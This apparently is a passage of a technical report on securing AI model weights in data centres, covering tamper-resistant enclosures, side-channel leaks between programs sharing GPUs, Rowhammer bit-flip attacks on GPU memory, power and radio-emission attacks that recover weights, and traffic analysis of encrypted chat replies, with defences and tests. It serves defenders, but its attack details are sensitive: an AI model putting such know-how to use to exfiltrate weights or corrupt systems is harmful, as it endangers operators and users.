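| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality components with ordinary protective coatings |
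| 2 | An opaque cover, and seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating; erasure of unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door; no undetected probing through vents; sensors for abnormal voltage and temperature, or tests showing that these conditions do not weaken security |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases unprotected keys; built-in protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; defences against fault injection |

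The largest practical difference is between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 device must react when someone opens its lid, but a Level 4 device must also react when someone drills through its side. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale that were rated Level 4 under the FIPS 140 standards, from IBM and Private Machines.

Thiergart and colleagues require at least FIPS Level 3 for the encryption devices between sites but set no level for accelerators. A certificate for an accelerator could be misleading, because the certified module might be only the small part that stores keys, while the compute cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted, have no physical protection. A buyer should ask for a drawing of the certified boundary.

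### Heat, cables and repairs

A module that only stores keys uses little power, so it can sit inside solid resin. But an NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, or about 86 kilowatts for a rack of 72, and its enclosure has to let that heat out.

Designers can put the barrier between the chip and its cooler, but it must then conduct heat extremely well. If the barrier added 0.01 °C for every watt, a B200 would run 12 °C hotter. Alternatively, they can enclose the cooler as well and let air or liquid through the walls. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe would lead from the outside to the chips.

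An attacker can also bypass an enclosure through its cables, because an interposer can intercept any unencrypted signal that crosses the boundary. In eight-GPU Hopper servers, the NVLink traffic between GPUs is unencrypted even in NVIDIA's protected mode. An answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, and calls this a deliberate trade-off for performance. It adds that an attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board and find a rare analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary protocol. This would delay a criminal, but a state could build the analyser. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic.

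Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic would take work equal to 3% of its computing power, and that encrypting the traffic to its memory would take 11%. It is therefore better to keep the GPU and its memory behind the same barrier than to encrypt the traffic between them. The H100 already has both in one package, which leaves no memory slot for an interposer like the one used in the TEE.fail attack.

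Repairs are the hardest problem for a large enclosure, because every legitimate opening gives an insider an opportunity. If 3% of accelerators fail each year, as in the earlier example of spare parts, the chance that an enclosure contains at least one failure within a year grows quickly with its size:

| Accelerators in the enclosure | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
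| 8 | 22% |
| 72 | 89% |

An operator could install spare accelerators from the start and leave failed ones in place. A 72-accelerator rack would need about 11 spares to last five years, plus a safety margin. This estimate excludes failures of pumps, network cards and power supplies. Spares are fairly easy to use if all accelerators connect through central switches, as in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. In Google's TPU clusters, each chip connects directly to its neighbours, so one failure disrupts the routes between others.

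### Protecting the chip, the card or the rack

Petrie and Aarne compare enclosures of different sizes. The table sets out the main trade-offs.

| | Chip package | Card | Server or rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a breach, the attacker reaches | One chip, probably with tools such as a focused ion beam | One accelerator | Many accelerators, and the host if it is inside |
| Traffic that needs encryption | Everything leaving the package | Everything leaving the card | Everything leaving the enclosure |
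| Cooling | Through a very thin barrier | Through a barrier or pipes | Air or liquid through the walls |
| After a failure | Replace the package or card | Replace the card | Use spares, or open the enclosure and inspect it |
| Who can add it | Chip maker, years ahead | Card maker or specialist | Server maker, specialist or operator |

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues ask chip makers to use anti-tamper technology from design to integration. A barrier around the GPU package could cover the cores and memory they want protected, but it would not have stopped TEE.fail, an attack on the host processor's memory. As long as the GPU's protection depends on the host, the host needs an enclosure too.

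Chip-level protection would also take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with new circuits would displace older ones at the leading AI companies 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. For hardware that operators buy now, an enclosure around the server or rack is the realistic choice. They can later combine it with protected chips, and the enclosure would then make it harder to bring delicate tools near the chip.

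The enclosure can be as large as the whole building. The SL5 draft requires at least two authorised people to stay together in rooms that contain sensitive hardware, and requires double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is outside a locked container. Goodin reported that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes, so if the alarm is on the door of the room, the guards might arrive too late. Sensors further out would give them more time, and a tamper switch on each server could erase its keys automatically.

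### False alarms that erase keys

A false alarm can trigger a tamper response that does damage. If each accelerator's sensors gave one false alarm every 1,000 years on average, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have 100 a year, or about one every four days. If each alarm permanently disabled a $40,000 accelerator, the losses would cost $4 million a year, and every alarm could also interrupt a training run. Petrie and Aarne therefore make a low false-alarm rate a design requirement.

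Designers have to choose how many sensors must detect tampering before the hardware responds. If any one of ten sensors can trigger the response, an attacker has to deceive all ten, but each faulty sensor causes a false alarm. Requiring two sensors to detect tampering would remove most false alarms, but an attacker could then trip one without triggering the response. Petrie and Aarne favour sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker has no single point to disable.

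A staged response would reduce the downside of that choice. After an ambiguous reading, the accelerator could erase its weights and temporary keys, which staff could reload after inspecting it. It would erase its identity key only after a clear breach, such as a cut mesh. The first stage has to erase the weights and temporary keys completely, without waiting for a second reading, because an attacker could use the delay to copy the weights from memory.

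Sensors also give a saboteur a new way to stop a cluster. Someone who can overheat a room or disturb its power supply could make thousands of devices erase their keys at once. An operator that fears sabotage should test what happens during a cooling failure, keep protected copies of the keys elsewhere, and avoid any response that destroys the hardware.

### Why secure modules may not stay secure

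Petrie and Aarne think hardware security favours attackers more than cryptography does. A cipher can survive decades of public study, but makers of secure modules often keep their defences secret, which suggests they expect close study to reveal weaknesses. Researchers have broken an older IBM module, but nobody has publicly broken the current Level 4 devices. Few outsiders have the information or the money to try, so the lack of a public break is only moderate evidence that these devices are secure. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, at an unknown cost per device.

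How much that cost deters an attacker depends on what they want, so an enclosure that is good enough to enforce a treaty may be too weak to protect a model's weights. Suppose opening one enclosure without triggering it costs $1 million. A country that wanted to free 10,000 accelerators from an agreed limit would have to spend $10 billion, and would have trouble hiding the work from inspectors. A thief who wants the weights may need to open only one server that holds a full copy, and $1 million is a small part of the $1 billion budget in SL5's threat model.

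Operators can limit what a thief gains from breaking into one enclosure by giving each enclosure its own keys and, where possible, dividing the model among several servers. Before ordering thousands of enclosures, a buyer should also give a few to an outside laboratory, with full design documents and several months to break them. If the maker refuses to share the documents, the buyer has to rely on attackers never obtaining them.

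## Leaks and bit flips between programs sharing an accelerator

Locks and enclosures keep an attacker's equipment out of a server, but an attacker can sometimes run a program on the victim's accelerator without entering the building. Cloud providers let customers share GPUs because small jobs would otherwise leave most of an expensive chip idle. A hostile program on a shared GPU can measure small delays that reveal what another program is doing. On some cards, it can also change data it has no permission to write.

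### Time-slicing and hardware partitions

With time-slicing, programs take turns using the whole GPU, and their data stays in the same memory chips between turns. NVIDIA also offers a service that runs several programs at once. Colfax Research's *Sharing NVIDIA® GPUs at the System Level* notes that with either method the programs must run under the same operating system, and that a crash in one can cause another to crash.

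NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware instead. An A100 or H100 can have up to seven partitions, each with its own compute cores and share of the cache and memory. A cloud provider can assign each partition to a different customer's virtual machine. According to NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU*, the customers' programs then run at the same time without competing for shared resources. Security depends on this being true, because a program can measure any competition it encounters.

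### How a delay reveals another program

One program can spy on another through the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The spy fills part of the cache with its own data, waits briefly and reads the data again. If reads take, for example, 200 clock cycles from the cache and 500 from main memory, a 500-cycle read means another program has pushed that data out of the cache.

One slow read reveals very little, but the spy can repeat the measurement thousands of times a second. It then compares the pattern with recordings of known programs, usually with a machine-learning classifier. The comparison may reveal which model the victim is running or roughly how long an answer was, but not the victim's data itself.

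Other shared parts leak in much the same way. A translation lookaside buffer (TLB) stores recent conversions from a program's addresses to physical memory addresses, and one program can push out another's entries. A link such as NVLink slows down when busy. When the driver moves memory pages between the processor and the GPU, one program's request may have to wait for another's.

Researchers also build covert channels, in which a program on the victim's side deliberately causes delays to send data to the spy. This requires malicious code on both the victim's and the spy's side, for example in an altered software library. The speed of a covert channel roughly indicates how much information the shared part can carry.

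### From the first attacks to LeftoverLocals

In 2018, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed in *Rendered Insecure* that a program could identify the websites another program was drawing on the same GPU and infer part of a neural network's structure. Some of their attacks read the GPU's performance counters, which developers use to find out why a program is slow. NVIDIA later let administrators block ordinary users from these counters.

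*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) extended such attacks to separate GPUs connected by NVLink in one server. MIG was available by then, but the older Pascal and Volta machines did not support it.

In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear their local memory, a small working area beside the compute cores, when a program finished with it. The next program could read the leftover data without measuring timing, and the researchers used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They did not find the flaw on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested. LeftoverLocals was more serious than most timing leaks because it exposed actual data, but it was also easier to fix, by clearing the memory between programs.

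### What MIG leaves shared

MIG does not divide every part of the chip. In 2023 researchers found that all partitions share the last level of the TLB and built a covert channel through it. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) explains that sharing lets a busy partition use entries the others don't need. Dividing the TLB would close this channel but could slow some programs.

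*Veiled Pathways* (2024) found further leaks through the GPU's video and image processing circuits and through its memory speed, which changes with demand. Giving each customer separate memory does not hide these changes, because they affect every customer. In *Behind Bars* (2026), Cheng Gu, Levine and colleagues found that even the cache, which MIG does divide, leaks when programs use memory barriers, instructions that wait for earlier memory operations to finish. They add that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, MIG also provides the isolation for confidential computing on shared GPUs.

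Separate virtual machines don't prevent leaks either. Jin, Guo and Zhang used TLB timing to spy on another virtual machine on the same GPU. They identified the web pages a virtual-desktop user was viewing and revealed hidden opponents in the game *Counter-Strike 2*.

### PAGE404, Migraine and NVBleed

The most detailed recent study concerns NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly and counts how often it reads each 2-megabyte region. After 256 reads of a region, the driver moves the page in use to the GPU's own, faster memory.

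*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, shared by all MIG partitions. If a neighbour's activity takes over a counter, the spy's count restarts and its page does not move when expected. The partitions also share a driver, so a busy neighbour can delay the move. The spy needs only an ordinary user's rights in its own partition.

| What the spy tried to learn | Choices | Result |
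|---|---|---|
| Which GPU program the victim ran | 25 | 94% correct |
| Which processor program the victim ran, without using the GPU | 25 | 89% correct |
| Which language model the victim ran | 20 | 94% correct |
| Which language model, after training the classifier at another cloud provider | 20 | 72% correct |
| How many tokens one model processed | 20 prompts | Average error of 4.6 tokens |

Random guessing among 20 models would be right 5% of the time, so 72% is a strong result. An attacker could therefore prepare on a rented machine and then spy on a customer somewhere else.

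A commercial service would be harder to spy on. The largest model tested had about 3 billion parameters, and the token test handled one prompt at a time, while a busy service processes many at once. The classifier that worked across providers relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which may happen only once in several weeks. The token test also appears to have used new recordings of the same 20 prompts, so it is weak evidence that the attack works on prompts the attacker has never seen.

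NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not require a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the spy gets no prompts or weights, but a customer can't rely on MIG to hide which model it runs. The researchers expect a refined version of the attack could count a victim's memory accesses to within 5%.

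A covert channel through the counters carried 8,500 bits a second, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. That is far too slow to steal a large model's weights, but the channel could send a 32-byte encryption key in 0.03 seconds. A second channel, through delays in the driver, was almost as fast but worked in only about half the runs.

The team suggests giving each partition its own counters and isolating its use of the driver. Virtual GPUs would provide separate drivers, but NVIDIA does not support virtual GPUs on Arm processors such as the GH200's. Even where they are supported, they might not be enough. Nazaraliyev and colleagues report that *Migraine* (2026), by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, demonstrates a leak between MIG partitions even when each belongs to a separate virtual GPU. The leak uses page faults, which occur when a program tries to access memory that is not yet in place.

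*NVBleed* (2025) examined NVLink again, on a server with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. Two programs on different GPUs could exchange about 70,600 bits a second by competing for the link, with 4.8% of them wrong. That is eight times as fast as the PAGE404 channel. *NVBleed* also describes two complete spying attacks, one of which reads NVLink's performance counters.

### Which data centres are exposed

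PAGE404 and Migraine matter most to operators that give MIG partitions to customers who don't trust one another. The two complete attacks in NVBleed put the spy and the victim in the same virtual machine, which a cloud provider would rarely do with two customers. P100s and V100s are also old, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that a spy would struggle to fill modern links because they are so fast.

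The customers most worth spying on often don't share a GPU, because a large model needs several whole GPUs. Gu and colleagues point out that if a confidential virtual machine has a GPU to itself, an attacker would usually have to break into that machine before trying a cache or MIG attack.

An AI company that owns its GPUs can still have untrusted programs running on them. A downloaded model, a software package in a training script, or an AI agent that writes and runs its own code may share a chip with a sensitive job. The company should therefore be as careful as a cloud provider about which programs can share a GPU.

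### How repeated reads change a weight

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. If a program reads one row many times in quick succession, the neighbouring rows lose charge and some of their bits may change, an effect called Rowhammer. Memory chips regularly restore the charge in every row, and do so more often for the neighbours of heavily used rows, so an attack works only if it changes bits before the chip restores their charge.

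Researchers had studied Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated an attack, GPUHammer, on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. GPUHammer had to overcome undocumented defences and work out which memory addresses were physically close together, information that GPUs hide from programs. On an RTX A6000 workstation card, it produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte. Tom's Hardware reported that this was enough to reduce an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 possible answers.

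So few flips can ruin a model because of the way computers store its weights. A common 16-bit format has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For most numbers, the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent field contains 14. Flipping its top bit adds 16:

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 01110 = 14 | 0000000000 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 |
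| After | 0 | **1**1110 = 30 | 0000000000 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 |

Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight stored in FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format, changes 0.5 to 32,768. The weight is then 65,536 times too large, and its effect can overwhelm everything else in that part of the calculation. Flipping the lowest fraction bit would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005, which would hardly matter. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format widely used for AI, flipping the top exponent bit would turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

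A random bit flip in a 16-bit weight has a one in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. In almost all trained weights that bit is 0, so the attacker also needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1. The flip does not change the file on disk, so reloading the model repairs the damage.

### GeForge and control of the GPU's memory

A bit flip in the GPU's page tables is much more dangerous than one in a weight. These tables translate each program's addresses into physical ones and so determine which memory it can reach. In *GeForge* (2026), Wan, Guo and colleagues flipped one bit in the directory that points to the page tables, which made the GPU use a false table the attacker had prepared. An ordinary program could then read and write all the GPU's memory, including other users' data. It could also take over the host if the IOMMU, the circuit that restricts devices' access to host memory,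 was off.

The GeForge attack caused more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a popular desktop card. An independent team tested another attack, GDDRHammer, on 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and got about 64 times as many flips on average as earlier work. *GPU Memory Exploits*, by both teams, warns that any modern GPU with GDDR6 may be vulnerable.

Turning on the IOMMU does not always protect the host. GPUBreach, also from 2026, took control of a host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to the NVIDIA driver's buffers, and GPUBreach used this access to corrupt the driver's data and trigger bugs in the driver (The Hacker News, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* adds that the researchers could extract a language model's weights from GPU memory under certain conditions.

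### Why error correction stopped being enough

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the GPU repair some errors. On these cards, it can correct one wrong bit in a protected block and detect, but not correct, two. If three bits are wrong, it may "correct" the block to another wrong value without warning.

In 2025, NVIDIA advised turning on ECC, which stopped GPUHammer. In its *GPUHammer* bulletin, AMD likewise expected ECC to detect any corruption on its GDDR6 cards. In August 2026, the Toronto researchers who developed GPUHammer published GPUThor, which hammers memory much more intensively. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives results for four workstation cards.

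| Attack | Cards | Flips without ECC | Main effect | With ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | About 16 per gigabyte | Ruined a model's accuracy | Stopped |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and others | Over 1,100 on the RTX 3060 | Control of GPU memory, and of the host without an IOMMU | Should stop single flips |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,000 to 377,000 per gigabyte | Crashes, silent errors, control of the host | Still works |

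In a day of testing on an RTX A6000 with ECC on, the GPUThor attack caused 11 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one silent error. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the card flagged itself as defective within a day, and that one takeover that took 21.9 hours with the older method now takes 1.1 minutes. The team planned to release the attack code on 15 November 2026.

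The large accelerators that train AI models use a different type of memory, HBM, and the researchers found no flips in it. But GDDRHammer and GeForge suggest that error correction inside the memory chips of the A100 and H100 probably hides single flips, so a stronger attack might still succeed. The Next Web also cites a report that the takeover might work on A100s, which use the same class of error correction as the workstation cards.

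Data centres also use GDDR6, usually in cheaper cards for smaller jobs. OSG (2026), a consortium of research computing centres, warned its members that its pool had included A10s, which use this memory, although NVIDIA has not confirmed that they are vulnerable. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, which it says can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The claim that this can block the takeover seems optimistic after GPUBreach, especially since GPUThor reuses GPUBreach's code for the last step.

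### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it protects against | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant per accelerator | Other customers' timing attacks and flips on the same GPU | Untrusted code in the tenant's own jobs; links and drivers shared with other GPUs | Idle hardware |
| MIG partitions | Most cache and memory contention; crashes in a neighbour's program | Shared TLB, counters, driver and memory speed | Less flexible use of the chip |
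| Clearing memory between programs | Leftover data, as in LeftoverLocals | Timing leaks, bit flips | A short delay at each change of user |
| Error correction | Single flips; detects double flips | Some triple flips, timing leaks | On GDDR6 cards, some memory and speed |
| Blocking performance counters | Attacks that read the counters | Attacks that need only a clock, such as PAGE404 | Developers lose a tool for speeding up programs |
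| Runtime monitoring | Repeated memory errors, unusual traffic | Quiet attacks and ones that finish quickly | Staff time, false alarms |

Giving each tenant a whole accelerator is the best general defence, but it can be expensive. A customer whose job needs one seventh of an H100 would have to pay for the whole GPU. An operator can reduce the waste by letting jobs from the same customer share a GPU, as long as that customer trusts all the code in those jobs.

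For customers who accept some leakage, MIG is much better than time-slicing. It also gives each partition its own memory controllers, which should keep an attacker's memory rows away from a neighbour's. This separation may not stop an attack like GeForge, in which the attacker corrupts the tables that control its own access.

Software can also reduce contention within a shared GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes TLB-pilot, which assigns programs to groups of compute cores that don't share the same last-level TLB. This closes the channel through that TLB but not the others.

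On a GPU with MIG, each partition has its own performance counters, so a monitor inside the victim's partition can't detect an attacker in another. The operator needs a monitor on the host that covers the whole chip. For attacks between GPUs, *Spy in the GPU-box* suggests monitoring NVLink traffic. It also recommends that normal programs send data in fewer, larger transfers, which would make a spy's frequent small ones easier to spot.

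Memory errors are a clearer warning. Single-bit flips are far more common than double ones, so a Rowhammer attack should cause a burst of corrected errors before it causes a crash. A takeover may take only a minute, so the monitor should stop the suspect program automatically rather than wait for someone to read an alert.

Periodically rehashing the weights in memory can also reveal flips. On an H100, one check a minute would take less than 0.1% of the GPU's time if the hash is simple enough to compute as fast as the memory can be read. The check would not detect an attacker who only reads the weights.

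### Testing isolation

A setting can be on in the management software but have no effect on the GPU, so the operator should test each defence from an ordinary customer's account.

- **Separate accelerators.** Staff start jobs from two test accounts, many times and at busy hours, and compare the serial numbers of the physical GPUs. They also search the scheduler's records for any GPU that served two customers at once.
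- **Cleared memory.** One account fills the GPU's main and local memory with a known pattern and exits. A second account then looks for the pattern in memory it has not yet written to. Staff repeat this after a crash, because the normal clean-up may not run then.
- **Blocked counters.** A program with no special rights tries to read the performance counters, including those for NVLink. Every attempt should fail.
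- **Error correction and alerts.** Staff confirm that ECC is on for each card, then feed simulated errors into the monitoring system and time its response. Any real Rowhammer test should use a spare card, since it could leave the card unusable.
- **Partitions.** Two cooperating programs in different partitions try to exchange a random message. The PAGE404 team has published its code, which gives operators of GH200s a starting point.

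The partition test produces a number that staff can track after each driver update. If a channel sends *r* bits a second and a fraction *p* of them arrive wrong, the useful rate is roughly

r × (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

For the 8,500-bit-per-second PAGE404 channel with 1.5% errors, this gives about 7,500 useful bits a second. If noise from a new driver makes 40% of the bits arrive wrong, the useful rate falls to about 250 bits a second, but a 256-bit key could still leak in about a second. The useful rate reaches zero only when half the bits are wrong, because the receiver is then just guessing.

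## Leaks through power, radio emissions and traffic patterns

Timing attacks on a shared GPU require the attacker to run a program on the victim's hardware. An attacker who can't do that may still be able to measure the chip's power use or radio emissions, and one farther away can watch the encrypted traffic leaving the building.

### Why power use depends on the data

A chip represents each bit as a voltage on a wire. Changing a bit moves electric charge, which takes energy, while leaving it unchanged takes almost none. Replacing 00000101 in a register with 00000110 flips two bits, while replacing it with 11111010 flips all eight and draws slightly more current. The changing current also creates a changing magnetic field, which a small coil of wire can pick up.

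Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by inputs the attacker knows, and its power use rises with the number of 1s in the result. The attacker tries each possible weight, predicts the number of 1s for every input, and checks which predictions rise and fall with the measurements. In this invented example, the secret weight is 5:

| Input | Measured power | 1s if the weight is 3 | 1s if the weight is 5 | 1s if the weight is 9 |
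|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5.9 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Correlation with measured power** | | 0.11 | **0.99** | 0.44 |

A neural network adds many such products together, one or a few at a time. Once the attacker knows the first weight, they can predict the running total and guess the next weight, so they never have to guess all the weights at once.

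On a real chip, thousands of other circuits add noise that hides the signal. Averaging *n* measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*, so if the noise grows tenfold, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many measurements.

### Attacks on small devices and one desktop card

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; USENIX Security Symposium, 2025) used this method to recover weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. The researchers removed the heat sink and placed a probe near the capacitors that smooth the chip's power supply. On the older board, collecting the measurements took ten days and aligning them took another day or two. Each weight then took about six minutes to compute. The attack assumes the attacker knows the network's architecture, but *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) used emissions and timing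 to tell architectures apart.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix arithmetic in modern NVIDIA GPUs. It also tested a desktop RTX 4090 running a language model, with an antenna a metre away behind glass. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) targeted the answers, rather than the weights, of a model running on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5.

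| Attack | Device | Position of the probe | What it recovered | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Between two capacitors | 9,564 parameters from two layers | Up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | Between three capacitors | 316 parameters from one layer | Up to 3 million |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | Above the compute units | All 288 weights of one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |
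| *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | One metre away, behind glass | Partial information about single weights | 2 million |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Under the board, at the processor | Words in the model's answers | 120,750 in all |

The team describes the RTX 4090 result as a proof of concept that is not yet practical. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in each sum. In three tests, the correct value for the eighth ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates.

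Alhalawani and colleagues were 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 medical and other sensitive words the model had produced. For words missing from the training recordings, the correct word was among their top 100 guesses, out of 128,256 possibilities, 67% of the time. That would often reveal the subject of a conversation but not its wording. The team fixed the processor's speed and marked the start of each calculation with an electrical signal that a real attacker would not have.

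TPUXtract, a 2024 attack on Google's small Edge TPU, recovered the settings that describe a neural network's layers, but did not recover its weights. An attacker could use those settings to copy the design and train a similar model, but could not run the victim's model without the weights.

### How far this carries over to a data centre

None of these attacks recovered weights from a data-centre accelerator. The physics is the same there, but several things make the attack harder.

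The Orin Nano has 8 blocks of compute cores and an H100 has 132. If every block added an equal amount of independent noise and the probe picked up all of them, attacking an H100 would take about 16 times as many measurements. *BarraCUDA* suggests placing a separate probe over each block instead. But the blocks of a working H100 sit under a cooler, and removing it would quickly shut down the GPU.

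The attacks on 8-bit weights isolate one weight by setting some inputs to zero, which doesn't work on language models because they first convert each word into a fixed list of numbers. As with PAGE404, simultaneous requests to a busy service would blur the signal that revealed words on the Raspberry Pi.

The number of weights is probably the largest obstacle. At six minutes each, recovering 70 billion weights would take 10,000 machines about 80 years. Faster computers and better methods will shorten this time, but an attacker able to hold a probe against a running server for weeks would probably have easier ways to steal the model.

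Smaller secrets are easier to steal. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights, and *Kraken* points out that a thief would need only those. Extracting 4 million extra weights would take 1,000 machines 17 days. Encryption and identity keys are smaller still, so a buyer should insist on side-channel tests for the root of trust even if it accepts some leakage from the compute cores.

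*CloakLM* (2026), which concerns the theft of models from GPU servers, excludes power leaks because they typically give indirect information and depend on strong assumptions. That seems right for weights today, but indirect information can matter; for example, the RTX 4090's emissions clearly showed how many tokens the model generated.

Some power attacks work without a probe. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes a remote attack that recovered a model's inputs from the power use of programmable chips in a cloud. Operators should therefore restrict access to detailed power readings, including those available through the BMC. Such readings are usually too slow to expose a weight, but they can show when a training run starts or stops.

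### What encrypted replies reveal

Chat services usually send each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but adds only a constant number of bytes, so an observer can work out each token's length and see when it arrives. An internet provider or a government could record this without access to the server.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether traffic patterns reveal the subject of a question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions and sent them all to 28 commercial models. They then trained classifiers on the encrypted replies. The best classifier scored over 97% for 17 of the models, where 100% would mean ranking every reply about money laundering above every other reply. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

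The researchers then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5–20% of those conversations with no false alarms. The experiment was too small to confirm this projection. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be about one in 4,000. An observer who found 20% of the target conversations would then get about 13 false alarms for each correct one. A government might still find the flagged conversations useful, particularly if the same person appeared in several of them. The study tested only one subject, so it provides little evidence about others, such as health or politics.

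OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding text of random length to each piece of a reply. Cloudflare had already done so after an earlier attack that reconstructed answers from token lengths. The study measured this defence and two others:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
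| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These figures are for versions of GPT-4o mini, where the defences worked less well than on most models. For most of the others tested, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, think padding probably makes the attack impractical for now. But a score of 92.9% is not very reassuring, and they found that classifiers improved with more training data.

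Sending packets of one size at a fixed rate would hide much more. Suppose a service sends each user 512 bytes five times a second. An answer generated at 50 tokens a second needs only about 200 bytes a second, so the service would send about 13 times as much data as necessary. It would also have to keep sending after the answer ended, or an observer could still measure the answer's length.

Padding replies conflicts with the upload cap described earlier. With 10,000 users, the padded replies would total about 26 megabytes a second, and a compromised server could fill the padding with model weights. At that rate, it could send out a terabyte in 11 hours. A separate device at the boundary, rather than the server, should therefore apply the cap first and then add the padding.

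### Masking, shuffling and noise

Masking splits a secret into random shares so that no single share reveals anything about it. To mask a weight of 5 in 8-bit arithmetic, where results wrap around at 256, the chip might pick the random number 83 and store 83 and 178, which add up to 5 after wrapping. To multiply the weight by 3, the chip multiplies each share by 3 and gets 249 and 22, which add up to 15 after wrapping. It picks a new random number each time, so the power used for either share has no consistent relationship to the weight.

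An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares, but this is much harder when the measurements are noisy. As a rough rule, the number of measurements needed is squared, so an attack that took 10,000 now takes about 100 million. This protection requires the chip to do at least twice as many multiplications and to have a constant supply of random numbers. Steps such as checking whether a sum is negative need special circuits, because neither share alone reveals the answer.

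Shuffling randomizes the order of the calculations. If a multiplication can happen at any of 16 moments, an attacker who watches only one of them needs about 256 times as many measurements, but one who adds together the signals from all 16 needs only about 16 times as many. *BarraCUDA* recommends shuffling, but *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) objects that it assumes a chip works through its calculations one after another, while GPUs and TPUs do many at once.

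Kurian and colleagues propose a defence for chips already in use. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights but similar accuracy, and the program switches between them at random. On an Edge TPU, they protected two layers of an image classifier with three versions each. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, but each answer took 62 milliseconds instead of 20. The leakage scores for the two layers fell by 71% and 49%. By the square rule, an attacker would need roughly 12 and 4 times as many measurements. An attacker who needed one day before would now need less than two weeks, which is a small gain for tripling the running time.

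Circuits that generate noise follow the same rule, and they add to the power and cooling that the operator must provide. Filters on the power supply hide fast changes in power use from someone who taps the cable outside, but not from someone with a probe beside the chip. In *BarraCUDA*, the capacitors that smooth the supply were among the best places to pick up the signal.

### Racks with 100 dB of shielding

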